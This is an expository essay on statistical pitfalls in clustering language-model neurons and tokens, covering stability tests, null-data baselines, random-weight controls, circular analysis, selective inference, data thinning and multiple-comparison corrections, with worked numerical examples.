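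Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, call a method stable if its instability goes to zero as the samples grow. By this definition, a method that always puts everything into one cluster is perfectly stable. They also prove that methods like k-means, which look for the division with the lowest score, are stable if a single division has the lowest score for the whole source, whether or not that division makes sense. With enough data, the scores on any sample come close to the scores for the whole source, so any two large samples lead to nearly the same division.

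In their counterexample, the data have three groups, two of them closer to each other than to the third, and a researcher asks k-means for two clusters. Suppose one neuron has activations near 0 on a third of the tokens, near 4 on another third and near 10 on the rest. Merging the first two groups gives a sum of squares of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ for every three tokens, and merging the last two gives $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$. K-means therefore merges the first two groups in every large sample, and the clusters from different token sets agree almost perfectly even though there are three groups.

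If the groups lie at 0, 5 and 10, both mergers give 12.5, and random variation in the sample determines which one is chosen. Two samples then lead to different divisions about half the time, and when they do, the adjusted Rand index is only about 0.10. Instability shows that the number of clusters is wrong here, but only because the groups are evenly spaced. Ben-David and colleagues expect most real data to lack this symmetry and conclude that stability is the wrong tool for choosing the number of clusters.

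Larger samples can make clusters repeat more often even when the clusters aren't real groups. In another of their examples, the data form two groups, spread evenly within two separate intervals of equal length, but the researcher asks for three clusters. K-means therefore has to split one interval, and it splits the one with more points. If one interval holds 51% of the source, k-means splits the same interval in two samples of 100 points only about 51% of the time, but in two samples of 10,000 points about 96% of the time.

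Von Luxburg later qualified the result, which applies to an idealised k-means that always finds the best division. The actual method can stop at a worse one, depending on its starting centroids. With groups at 0, 4 and 10, the worse division has centroids at 0 and 7. The group at 4 is closer to 7 than to 0, so a run that reaches this division stays there. Separate runs can therefore produce different clusters, which is a sign that something is wrong. Keeping the best of several runs is good practice, but it brings the method closer to the idealised version, so the researcher loses much of this warning.

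Von Luxburg expects the actual method to give stable results when the number of clusters is right and unstable results when it is too large, because different starting centroids then lead the method to split different groups. When the number is too small, the results can be stable or unstable. She limits these expectations to data with around ten clusters, not a hundred, so they offer little guidance for the 510 token clusters that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M.

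The theory treats the clustered objects as a sample, which fits tokens better than neurons, but a similar argument works for neurons. The k-means score depends only on the distances between objects, and when each neuron's row is standardised, these distances depend only on the correlations between neurons. As the token sets grow, the correlations settle at fixed values for the text source, so the best division settles too, unless two divisions tie for best.

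### Graded variation cut at the same place

Data with no groups can also give stable clusters. Ben-David and colleagues consider points spread evenly over an interval. For any number of clusters, k-means has exactly one best division, into pieces of equal length, so its clusters are stable.

Suppose many neurons' responses to rare words are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each response is measured on two token sets with a standard error of 0.02. With three clusters, k-means cuts near 0.33 and 0.67 on both sets. Only neurons close to a cut change cluster, about 4.5% of the total, and the adjusted Rand index is about 0.87. It would be 0.91 with two clusters and 0.83 with four. All three scores look good, even though the responses vary continuously and the "low", "medium" and "high" responders are not separate groups.

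If the clusters divide a continuous range, a plot of the responses will show that neurons are as common at the cuts as anywhere else. When the clustering used many variables, the researcher can project each neuron onto the line between two centroids and check whether neurons are scarce near the middle. This check works best with set A's clusters and set B's activations, because dividing noisy data can make a gap appear in that same data.

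### Lasting differences in firing rate, scale and layer

Sometimes the groups are real but have little to do with the claim. For rows that the analyst has not standardised, the squared distance between two neurons, averaged over tokens, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_{it}-a_{jt})^2 = (\mu_i-\mu_j)^2 + s_i^2 + s_j^2 - 2\rho_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

Suppose half the neurons have a mean activation of 1 and half a mean of 5, all with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in means adds 16 to the distance between neurons from different halves, while their correlation can change it by at most 4. With two clusters, k-means will separate high means from low ones, and it will do so on any text where the means stay about the same. The clusters would repeat almost perfectly, but they would not show which neurons respond to the same things.

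Standardising the rows removes differences in mean and scale, but firing rates can still affect the result. If two neurons are either on or off, with firing rates $f_i \le f_j$, their correlation cannot exceed

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{f_i\,(1-f_j)}{f_j\,(1-f_i)}}$$

If one neuron fires on 1% of tokens and another on 20%, the correlation between their firing can't exceed 0.20, even if the rarer neuron fires only when the other does. Two neurons that both fire on 20% of tokens can reach a correlation of 1. A method that groups neurons by correlation may therefore partly sort them by firing rate.

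Neurons in the same layer all receive the same list of numbers for each token. If this makes them more alike, the clusters may just follow the layers, which don't change with the text. The clusters of the twelve invented neurons match the shallow, middle and deep layers exactly, so finding the same clusters on set B could mean that the neurons in each group respond to the same words or only that they are at a similar depth.

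To check whether the clusters mainly reflect layer, mean activation or firing rate, the researcher can group the neurons by one of these properties and compare the groups with the clusters. If the clusters match these groups as closely as they match the clusters from other token sets, the clustering has added little. Clustering the neurons separately within each layer also removes the effect of layer.

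### Instability relative to a baseline

Because instability tends to grow with the number of clusters even in data without groups, researchers often divide it by a baseline. Von Luxburg describes two. For the first, the researcher generates several null datasets, clusters them in the same way and measures their instability:

$$\mathrm{Instab}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{Instab}}{\mathrm{Instab}_{\mathrm{null}}}$$

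The other baseline keeps the real clusterings but shuffles the labels among the objects, then measures how much the shuffled clusterings disagree:

$$\mathrm{Instab}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{Instab}}{\mathrm{Instab}_{\mathrm{perm}}}$$

In both cases, a value below 1 means the real clusters are more stable than the baseline. The reval package by Landi and colleagues uses a version of the second baseline.

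The evenly spread neurons show how different the two baselines can be. About 4.5% of the neurons change cluster between token sets. With random labels and three equal clusters, nearly two thirds would disagree even after the best renumbering, which gives a normalised instability of about 0.07 and would suggest very stable clusters. But null data spread evenly over the same range would have the same 4.5% of changes, for a normalised instability of 1. Random labels correct only for the number and sizes of the clusters, so almost any regularity in the data will give a lower instability than random labels do. Von Luxburg says that normalising often made no difference in her experience, although she had not studied it thoroughly.

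Null data also allow a significance test. Let $G$ be the real agreement score between sets A and B and $G_b$ the score from null dataset $b$ out of $B$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the field, gives the general formula for such a test:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}[G_b \ge G]}{B+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 null datasets and about 0.01 with 100. A small p-value rules out only the explanation that the null data represent, so the choice of null data matters more than the number of null datasets.

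### What different null data preserve

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for groups of brain cells that fire together, and several of their methods also work on activation tables. Tokens replace moments in time, and documents can replace separate trials.

| Change to the activation table | What it keeps | What it removes | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each token's activations across neurons | Each token's set of activations | All lasting differences between neurons | Neurons differ in some lasting way |
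| Shuffle each neuron's activations across tokens | Each neuron's mean and firing rate | Joint firing and runs of similar activations | Joint firing, if activations do not come in runs |
| Shift each neuron along the whole text | Means, firing rates and runs | Joint firing, including that due to shared topics | Neurons fire together |
| Shift each neuron within each document | The above, and each neuron's mean in each document | Joint firing on particular tokens | Neurons fire together for reasons other than shared topics |

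The first change gives the weakest baseline. It assigns every neuron a random mixture of all the neurons' activations, so their means and firing rates become almost equal and there are no stable differences to cluster on. Real neurons that differed only in firing rate would form clusters that repeat much more reliably, even if no two of them ever responded to the same thing.

One way to test whether a cluster is a real group is to shift each neuron's whole row of activations along the text by its own random offset, wrapping activations that run past the end back to the beginning. *Connecting the dots in the zona incerta*, which looks for groups of cooperating cells in mouse brains, notes that this preserves each cell's firing rate and internal temporal structure but destroys the correlations between cells. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* describes a method that repeats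 the shift 500 times and counts a correlation pattern as evidence of a group only if it is stronger than the 95th percentile of the shifted data.

To test whether neuron clusters repeat, the researcher would many times shift sets A and B separately, cluster each one, and record how well the two clusterings agree. If agreement is also high for the shifted sets, those clusters must reflect something other than joint firing, such as mean activation or firing rate. Comparing them with the original clusters shows whether that property explains the original clusters too.

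Shuffling each neuron's activations across tokens also preserves firing rates, but it breaks up runs of consecutive tokens on which a neuron fires. Unrelated neurons with long runs tend to have larger chance correlations than those without them. If each neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with its activation on the previous token, and that correlation falls off geometrically with distance, chance correlations between neurons are typically about three times as large as in shuffled data. Comparing against shuffled data would then make chance correlations look like evidence of joint firing.

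Reordering whole token columns leaves the correlations between neurons unchanged, so it cannot serve as a null for neuron clustering. *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, which studies taste processing in mice, uses two controls. Shifting each cell's activity separately alters joint firing, while reordering whole slices of time preserves joint firing but removes the patterns within each cell's activity. The second control is useful for claims about sequences, but like reordering tokens, it does not change the correlations between neurons.

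Shifting along the whole text can also mislead, because it removes correlation that comes from a shared topic. The two neurons in the earlier example, which are both more active on code than on prose but otherwise vary independently, have a correlation of 0.50 on a source that is half code. A shift along the whole text would bring this close to zero in the null data, so the neurons would seem to fire together beyond chance, even though they are related only by being more active on code. If each document is entirely code or entirely prose, a shift within documents preserves each neuron's mean in every document and leaves the correlation at 0.50. The null correlation then matches the observed one, so the shared topic is enough to explain it.

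Later processing can distort even plausible null data. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* (Stella, Bouss and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of making null data from recordings of brain cells. The classical method shifts each spike, or brief electrical pulse, in time by a small random amount. This often puts two spikes in the same short time interval, and the analysis counts them as one. The null data therefore contain fewer spikes and fewer chance patterns than the real data, which leads to many false positives. The team chose to shift whole trials instead, independently for each cell.

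Adding noise to activations before applying a firing threshold could cause a similar mistake, because the noise may change the firing rates. The safest course is to run the full analysis on the null data and check at the end that the properties the null data should preserve have not changed. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying attractor networks, runs the full analysis after every shift. It describes its shuffles as "empirical controls, not as absolute proofs".

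### Randomly initialised models

All these changes start from a trained model's activations. Another control tests whether the clusters depend on training. The researcher gives random weights to a model with the same architecture, runs both token sets through it and repeats the analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to social situations. They had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper shows that similar false findings occur in language models. It reports training simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using activations from BERT and, separately, from each of 100 randomly initialised copies. At every layer, the classifiers for the trained model did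 much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies.

Random models can do this because their input still carries information, and random layers can preserve much of it. In labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a classifier could partly predict the location of a place from the model's initial representation of its name, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. After that representation had passed through layers with random weights, the $R^2$ was still about 0.38. An analyst could therefore mistake information that was already in the words for something the layers had computed.

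A random model can also have repeatable neuron clusters. Before the activation function, the covariance between neurons $i$ and $j$ in the same layer is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{ij} = w_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_j$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the neurons' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the lists they receive. Random weights are still fixed weights, and a new sample from the same text source has nearly the same $\Sigma$. The correlations therefore come back on new tokens, and so can the clusters. High agreement shows that the network responds consistently to similar text, which any fixed network does, whether trained or not.

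*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* found that the number of neurons with a match in another model grows steadily with model size. In untrained networks, the same procedure found few matches and no systematic growth, so the matching procedure and the larger number of neurons can't explain the trend on their own. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the researchers misaligned the networks' inputs, which shows that it depends on neurons responding to the same tokens.

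The most relevant evidence for token clusters comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). The team studied sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features out of thousands. A language model described what activated each feature, and the team tested how well the description identified tokens that activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, Pythia models with random weights scored similarly to trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector as input.

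Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in trained models covered a wider range in later layers. Token clusters may well behave the same way. A random model that keeps all occurrences of "the" close together could produce a cluster for "the" on any token set, and that cluster would be stable and easy to describe. A cluster that groups different words with a similar role, or separates uses of the same word, is better evidence that the model has learned something.

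The kind of random model also matters. Heap and colleagues randomised all the weights in some versions but kept the trained input representations in another. Keeping them is better for testing whether the layers contribute to the clusters. They also matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, because training can greatly change the size of a model's weights. Without this step, clusters from the trained and random models might differ only because of the scale of the activations.

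### Readable clusters in Qwen2.5

Clusters can look convincing before anyone has tested their stability, as an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows. K-means sorted token activations after layer 20 into 64 clusters, then split these repeatedly until there were 2,048. It calculated the centroids from a random sample of one million of the nearly 25 million tokens in context. Many clusters were easy to describe, for example as place names or drug codes, and there were separate clusters for "in" after a verb and "in" at the start of a sentence.

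A second language model was then given 20 excerpts from one cluster and 20 decoys, each from a different cluster, and asked to pick the set that belonged together. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for features from a sparse autoencoder. The comparison favoured the clusters because their excerpts were the ones closest to each centroid. At 64 clusters, these 20 excerpts were the top 0.01% of candidates, while the autoencoder's top 20 were about half of its candidates.

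The judge's success shows that the centres of the clusters are coherent, but not where their boundaries lie or whether there are gaps between them. Tokens that lie close together in a model's internal space often have similar content, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for sentences in BERT. If k-means cut a continuous cloud of tokens into 64 arbitrary regions, the 20 tokens nearest the middle of each region would probably still look more alike than 20 tokens from different regions. To test this, the judge could compare decoys with the 20 nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen token. If the judge did as well on this test as on the original one, its success would not be evidence for the particular clusters that k-means found.

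The experiment also replaced a token's activation with one pointing in the direction of a centroid. In two examples, the model then continued as if the token belonged to that cluster. This suggests that the centroid represents something the model uses, but it doesn't test the boundaries between clusters either. The experiment did not repeat the clustering on a second sample, from different starting centroids, or in a randomly initialised model. The clusters may well be stable, but a 97% readability score is not evidence that they are.

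In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders scored almost as well on interpretability when some parts were kept at or near their random starting values during training (0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones). On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of the four designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. Clustering researchers could similarly plant known groups in artificial activation tables to test whether a method finds them, in addition to using null data to test whether it reports groups that do not exist.

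### Stability as a necessary condition

Repeating the analysis can still expose some false clusters. Levine and Domany, in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, imagine a scientist who measures the weight and shade of some mice and finds two clusters. The mice come from a single population, with measurements spread evenly over a figure of eight, and the gap between the clusters is an accident of the sample. Most other samples would have no such gap, so the method would not split them the same way. Repeating the analysis would therefore reveal a mistake that the scientist could not have found by examining the first sample more closely.

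Von Luxburg similarly defends stability, writing that completely unstable solutions "should not be considered at all", though she doubts that the most stable solution is always the best. A claim that neurons 5 to 8 form a group fails if those neurons do not cluster together on other tokens from the same source, even if the group looks easy to interpret.

Low agreement is evidence against the reported division, but real groups may still exist. If the data has three evenly spaced groups and k-means is set to find two clusters, the results will be unstable even though the groups are real. Setting it to find three would solve the problem. Too few tokens or too few starts can also make real groups appear unstable. Before concluding that there are no real groups, the researcher should try other numbers of clusters, more starts and more tokens.

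## Testing a trend on tokens that did not shape the clusters

A trend across clusters can be exaggerated even when the clusters are stable. Activations on set A contain sampling error as well as real differences, so clustering tends to group neurons with similar errors. If the researcher then compares the clusters on set A, those errors look like real differences between clusters. Using the same data to choose a comparison and to test it is called circular analysis, or double dipping.

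Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described the problem for brain research in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They examined all 134 functional brain scan (fMRI) papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers, and another 14% gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the distorted result, and the distortion may be small.

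In one of their simulations, a brain region responded equally to two conditions and not at all to two others. The team located the region by comparing the first condition with the fourth, then used the same data to compare the first with the second. A test at the 5% level found a difference in 20 of 100 runs, although there was none. The region was real, but noise had influenced which points at its edge the team included.

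### A median split of identical neurons

Suppose $n$ neurons all have the same true mean activation $\mu$, and set A measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$:

$$x_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

The researcher splits the neurons at the median. With many neurons the median is close to $\mu$, so the upper half consists of the neurons with positive errors. The average of a normal error, given that it is positive, is

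$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid \varepsilon > 0] = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{\varepsilon}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\varepsilon^2/2s^2}\, d\varepsilon = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,s$$

The lower half averages $-0.80s$, so the expected gap between the halves is about $1.6s$. The split also reduces the standard deviation within each half to $0.60s$. An ordinary t-test on $n$ neurons therefore gives a t statistic of about $1.32\sqrt{n}$, or 13 for 100 neurons, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference. Splitting the same neurons into thirds gives average errors of $-1.09s$, 0 and $1.09s$, so the average rises steadily across the three clusters even though the neurons are identical.

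Now the researcher keeps the two halves and measures the neurons on an independent set B, where $y_i = \mu + \eta_i$. A neuron's half depends only on $\varepsilon_i$, which gives no information about $\eta_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[y_i \mid \varepsilon_i > 0] = \mathbb{E}[y_i \mid \varepsilon_i < 0] = \mu$$

and the expected gap is zero. The observed gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of $2s/\sqrt{n}$, or $0.2s$ for 100 neurons.

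Real neurons differ. If their true means follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, the expected gap is $1.6\sqrt{v+s^2}$ on set A and $1.6\,v/\sqrt{v+s^2}$ on set B. With $v = s^2$, these are $2.26s$ and $1.13s$, so half the gap on A reflects true differences between neurons. The gap on B shows that these differences last, but it doesn't show that the neurons form separate groups.

The distortion is greater when the real differences are smaller. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters, using the same data that formed the clusters. The intervals contained the true difference 91% of the time when the signal was strong, but only 37% of the time when there was no signal.

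Testing a different statistic from the one used for clustering does not always prevent a false result. Suppose a researcher splits identical neurons into two groups by the sum of their mean activations on rare and common words, then tests the difference between the two means. If set A has 400 rare tokens and 4,000 common ones, the rare-word mean has ten times the error variance of the common-word mean, so neurons with a high sum tend to have a positive error on rare words. The correlation between sum and difference is $(10-1)/(10+1)$, or 0.82, so the false gap between the groups is 82% as large as if the researcher had split the neurons by the difference itself.

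### New tokens for neuron clusters

Carrying the clusters over solves the problem for neurons, because each neuron keeps its label from A while B provides a new measurement. The new measurement is $R_k(B) = R_k + e_k(B)$, and the error $e_k(B)$ averages zero for any clusters formed without set B. Re-clustering on B and testing the trend there would bring the bias back.

The test must also exclude set A's activations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neurons whose firing rates do not change overall after a manipulation. If researchers group these neurons by their activity before the manipulation, activity seems to increase in the group that started low. In the median split, the measured change from A to B would average $+0.8s$ in the lower half and $-0.8s$ in the upper half, although nothing had changed. The researcher should therefore compare the clusters' values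 on B, not their changes since A.

### Why splitting the data fails for token clusters

New tokens, unlike neurons, have no cluster labels yet. Suppose a neuron's activations on all tokens come from one normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The researcher clusters set A into two groups, with a boundary near the mean, and assigns each token in B to the nearest centroid. Tokens in B join the upper cluster because their activations are high, so the gap between the clusters' mean activations on B is again $1.6s$. The two sets are independent, but the labels in B come from the same activations that the researcher is testing.

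Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed this with simulated data that had no real clusters. They clustered a training set, labelled each test point using its nearest neighbours in the training set, and compared the clusters using only the test set. The standard test still produced far too many small p-values.

One solution is to assign the labels without using the activations under test. If a cluster from A seems to consist of full stops at the end of sentences, the researcher can find such full stops in B from the text alone and then measure their activations. Another is to cluster words instead of single tokens, using each word's average activation over its occurrences in A. Each word then keeps its label in new contexts, as a neuron would, and those contexts provide new measurements. However, averaging merges different uses of a word.

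### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues used an approach called selective inference to develop a test that uses a single dataset and corrects for the clustering. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no true difference. The selective p-value is the same probability calculated only over datasets that would have led to the same two clusters.

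To calculate it, the researcher keeps the shape of both clusters and everything outside them fixed, and moves the clusters together or apart along the line between their centroids. Let $S$ be the set of distances at which the method still returns these two clusters, and $d$ the observed distance. Then

$$p = P(\phi \ge d \mid \phi \in S), \qquad \phi \sim \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}\;\chi_q$$

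where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the cluster sizes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each variable, and $\chi_q$ is the distribution of the length of a list of $q$ independent standard normal numbers.

With two clusters of ten tokens, two variables and $\sigma = 1$, the probability that $\phi$ exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t^2/0.4}$. An observed distance of 1.5 therefore has an ordinary p-value of 0.004. If clustering returns the same clusters only at distances above 1.4, the selective p-value is $e^{-(1.5^2-1.4^2)/0.4}$, or 0.48, because almost any data that produced these clusters would have a distance about this large. If clustering returns them at all distances above 0.5, the selective p-value is 0.007.

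Gao and colleagues applied the test to gene activity in 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, divided into three clusters. The ordinary p-values were all below $10^{-307}$, but the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the cells were of three different types, the selective p-values were at most about $10^{-28}$. The test can also miss real differences. In data on penguins, three pairs of clusters containing different species had selective p-values from 0.07 to 0.71, although plots suggested large differences. The distances between these clusters were close to the smallest at which clustering would still have produced the same clusters.

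Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the method to k-means. Their test uses only datasets on which k-means would make the same assignments at every step, not just at the end. This restriction makes the calculation practical but reduces the test's power to detect real differences. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the approach to one variable at a time, which suits a trend in one statistic.

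These tests assume normally distributed data, independent objects and a known covariance between the variables. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, remove the need to know the covariance. In their simulations, the ordinary test gave false positives in 85 to 100% of cases where no difference existed, while the new test's error rate stayed at its stated level. The new test uses a stricter hypothesis, that every object in the two clusters has the same true mean. It also requires the two clusters together to contain more objects than there are variables.

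Activations do not meet the other two assumptions well. The activations of a neuron that fires only on a trigger word are far from normal, although values measured before $g$ may be closer to normal. Tokens from the same document are also correlated. Clustering document averages would reduce both problems, but the clusters would then describe documents instead of tokens. Before applying the test to tokens, an analyst should run it on null data with realistic correlations and check that about 5% of the p-values fall below 0.05.

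### Data thinning

Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, divide each observation into two independent parts instead of dividing the objects into two sets. For a normal observation $X$ with known variance $\sigma^2$, the researcher can draw a random number $W$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/4$ and compute

$$X^{(1)} = \frac{X}{2} + W, \qquad X^{(2)} = \frac{X}{2} - W$$

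The covariance of the two parts is $\sigma^2/4 - \sigma^2/4 = 0$, which for these normal variables means they are independent. The researcher clusters the first parts and tests the trend on the second parts. Every token has both parts, so each already has a cluster label for the test.

The covariance is zero only if the variance is right. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, derived the error rate when k-means splits a single normal group in two. If $\rho$ is the remaining correlation between the parts, the t statistic on the second parts is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of

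$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\pi/2-\rho^2}}$$

If the assumed variance is 10% too low, $\rho$ is about 0.05. A test at the 5% level then gives a false positive 7% of the time with 100 tokens, 26% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000, so larger samples make this error worse even though they make other estimates more reliable.

The right variance for tokens is hard even to define. A language model should give the same activation each time it reads the same text, so there is no measurement error to divide. The variance has to describe how much tokens of the same kind differ, which the researcher cannot calculate before knowing the kinds. Hivert and colleagues describe the same circularity for cells. Using the overall variance instead leaves the two parts correlated within each real group.

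Thinning each variable separately causes another problem when the variables are correlated. Hivert and colleagues did this for 500 genes in 454 cells of one type, then clustered the first parts and tested the second. The false positive rate was 100%, compared with 5% when they clustered and tested each gene on its own. Neurons are correlated too, so thinning activations one neuron at a time carries the same risk.

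The researcher also cannot thin a record of whether a neuron fired on each token, because *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that no method can thin a single yes-or-no observation. Data thinning is therefore of little use here. For neuron clusters, separate documents already provide independent measurements without any assumption about the distribution, and for token clusters, the assumptions that thinning requires rarely hold.

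### How set B loses its independence

Splitting the data does not provide an independent test if an earlier step used both parts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected brain locations using all of their scans, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified the task people were performing with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When the team selected locations without the test data, accuracy on the task fell to chance. Researchers make the same mistake if they pick the most active 1% of neurons using all documents before dividing the documents into A and B.

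Documents shared between sets A and B also carry the false gap from A into B. If a fraction $q$ of the documents is shared, the expected gap on set B between the halves of identical neurons is $1.6qs$. With 100 neurons and half the documents shared, this is $0.8s$, about four times the standard deviation of the gap.

Using set B to choose the number of clusters weakens the test in a similar way. If we try every number from two to ten and keep the one with the clearest trend, there are nine opportunities for a clear trend to appear by chance.

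Trying several token sets and reporting only the one that agrees has a similar effect. If three clusters have the same true value and equal, independent errors, their averages have a one in six chance of rising in the original order on each set. The chance that this happens on at least one of four sets is $1-(5/6)^4$, or 52%. A researcher who tries four sets should report all four.

### Many clusters and many ways to analyse them

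An independent set B makes each comparison valid, but a researcher may make thousands. With 64 clusters there are 2,016 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 100 false positives if no real differences existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below about 0.000025. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends selective inference to several pairs at once, for tests on the same data that formed the clusters.

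A claim about a trend often needs only one test. The researcher can choose weights $c_k$ that sum to zero before looking at set B, then test the single number

$$L = \sum_k c_k R_k(B)$$

For the three clusters of invented neurons, weights of −1, 0 and 1 make $L$ the deep cluster's response minus the shallow cluster's. This difference was 0.5 on set A. A large $L$ doesn't guarantee that the middle cluster's response lies between the other two, so claiming that the response rises at every step requires testing each step.

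Correcting for many tests does not remove the bias from reporting only the largest result. Neufeld, Perry and Witten simulated a group of candidates in which one had a true value of 4 and the others had a true value of 0, each measured with a standard deviation of 1. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the apparent winner contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. If a cluster stands out on set A, its value on set B is a better estimate than its value on set A.

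The choice of analysis adds more tests. Two places to measure activations (before or after $g$), two statistics, three cut-offs for "rare" and four numbers of clusters make 48 possible analyses. If all 48 were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 91%. The analyses are not independent because they use the same data, so the Bonferroni correction would be too strict.

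*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) recommends the minP method for such cases. The method repeatedly shuffles the data to remove the effect, reruns every analysis and records the smallest p-value. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the one from the unshuffled data. The paper cites a study that linked eating breakfast cereal to having sons, with a p-value of 0.0034. The study had tested many foods, and other researchers found that shuffled data gave a p-value that small about 28% of the time.

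To use minP for the response to rare words, the researcher could shuffle the labels "rare" and "common" among the words within each document, giving every occurrence of a word the same label. This preserves the correlations between neurons and the mix of topics, so a neuron that responds only to medical text would not produce a false result.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the analysis before computing anything on set B. Chang and colleagues advise planning both the modelling and the validation before starting. For neuron clusters, the plan should specify the neurons, their cluster labels, the activation statistic, the cut-offs, the weights, the expected direction and the size of set B. Mandl and colleagues note that setting data aside for validation can greatly reduce statistical power. This loss matters less for language models, because more text is usually easy to obtain. The researcher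 can explore freely on set A, then run the chosen analysis once on set B.

### Thousands of neurons, far fewer independent observations

Even a single planned test can go wrong if it counts each neuron as a separate observation. The earlier correction for correlated tokens applies to neurons too. If the errors of $n$ neurons in a cluster have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of the cluster's mean is $1+(n-1)\,r$ times what it would be if the neurons were independent. With 1,000 neurons and $r = 0.05$, the mean is only as precise as one from about 20 independent neurons, and a calculation that ignores the correlation gives a standard error seven times too small. Adding neurons hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below $r$ times that of a single neuron. At $r = 0.3$, which is more likely within a cluster, the mean of 1,000 neurons is only as precise as one from just over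 three independent neurons.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, calls this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to be sure.

Subtracting one cluster's mean from another's cancels the errors they share, so the standard error of $L$ can be smaller than a calculation from their separate standard errors would give. The researcher should estimate the standard error of $L$ directly, by resampling set B's documents and recalculating $L$ each time with the clusters fixed. Shuffling cluster labels among the neurons is not a substitute, because it breaks up groups of correlated neurons and so makes chance differences between clusters look smaller than they are.

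## How a second table strengthens or weakens a claimed trend

Suppose the researcher draws set B from the same text source as set A, with no shared documents, and keeps each of the twelve invented neurons in its set A cluster. The average responses to rare words on set B form a second table.

| Cluster | Set A | Set B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallow) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 (middle) | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
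| 3 (deep) | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Rise from cluster 1 to cluster 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

In both tables, the deep cluster responds more than the shallow one and the middle cluster falls between them, so the trend has the same direction and order but a different size. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) measures this difference with the ratio of the repeated result to the original, which is 0.4 here.

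The agreement on order is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose resampling documents gives a standard error of 0.2 for the difference between any two clusters, on either set. The step from the middle to the deep cluster is only 0.05 on set B. If the true step were 0.05, the measured step would still be negative on about 40% of token sets like B. The ratio of 0.4 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 2.5.

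### Why the rise usually shrinks

Regression to the mean can explain a smaller rise on new tokens. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, illustrate it with exam scores. Students with extremely high midterm scores tend to do less well on the final, because luck contributed to the high scores and usually does not repeat. Similarly, when a researcher reports a trend because it is large, sampling error probably increased it on set A but is equally likely to increase or decrease it on set B. This happens even if the clusters come from layer numbers alone, so it adds to the bias from clustering and testing on the same tokens.

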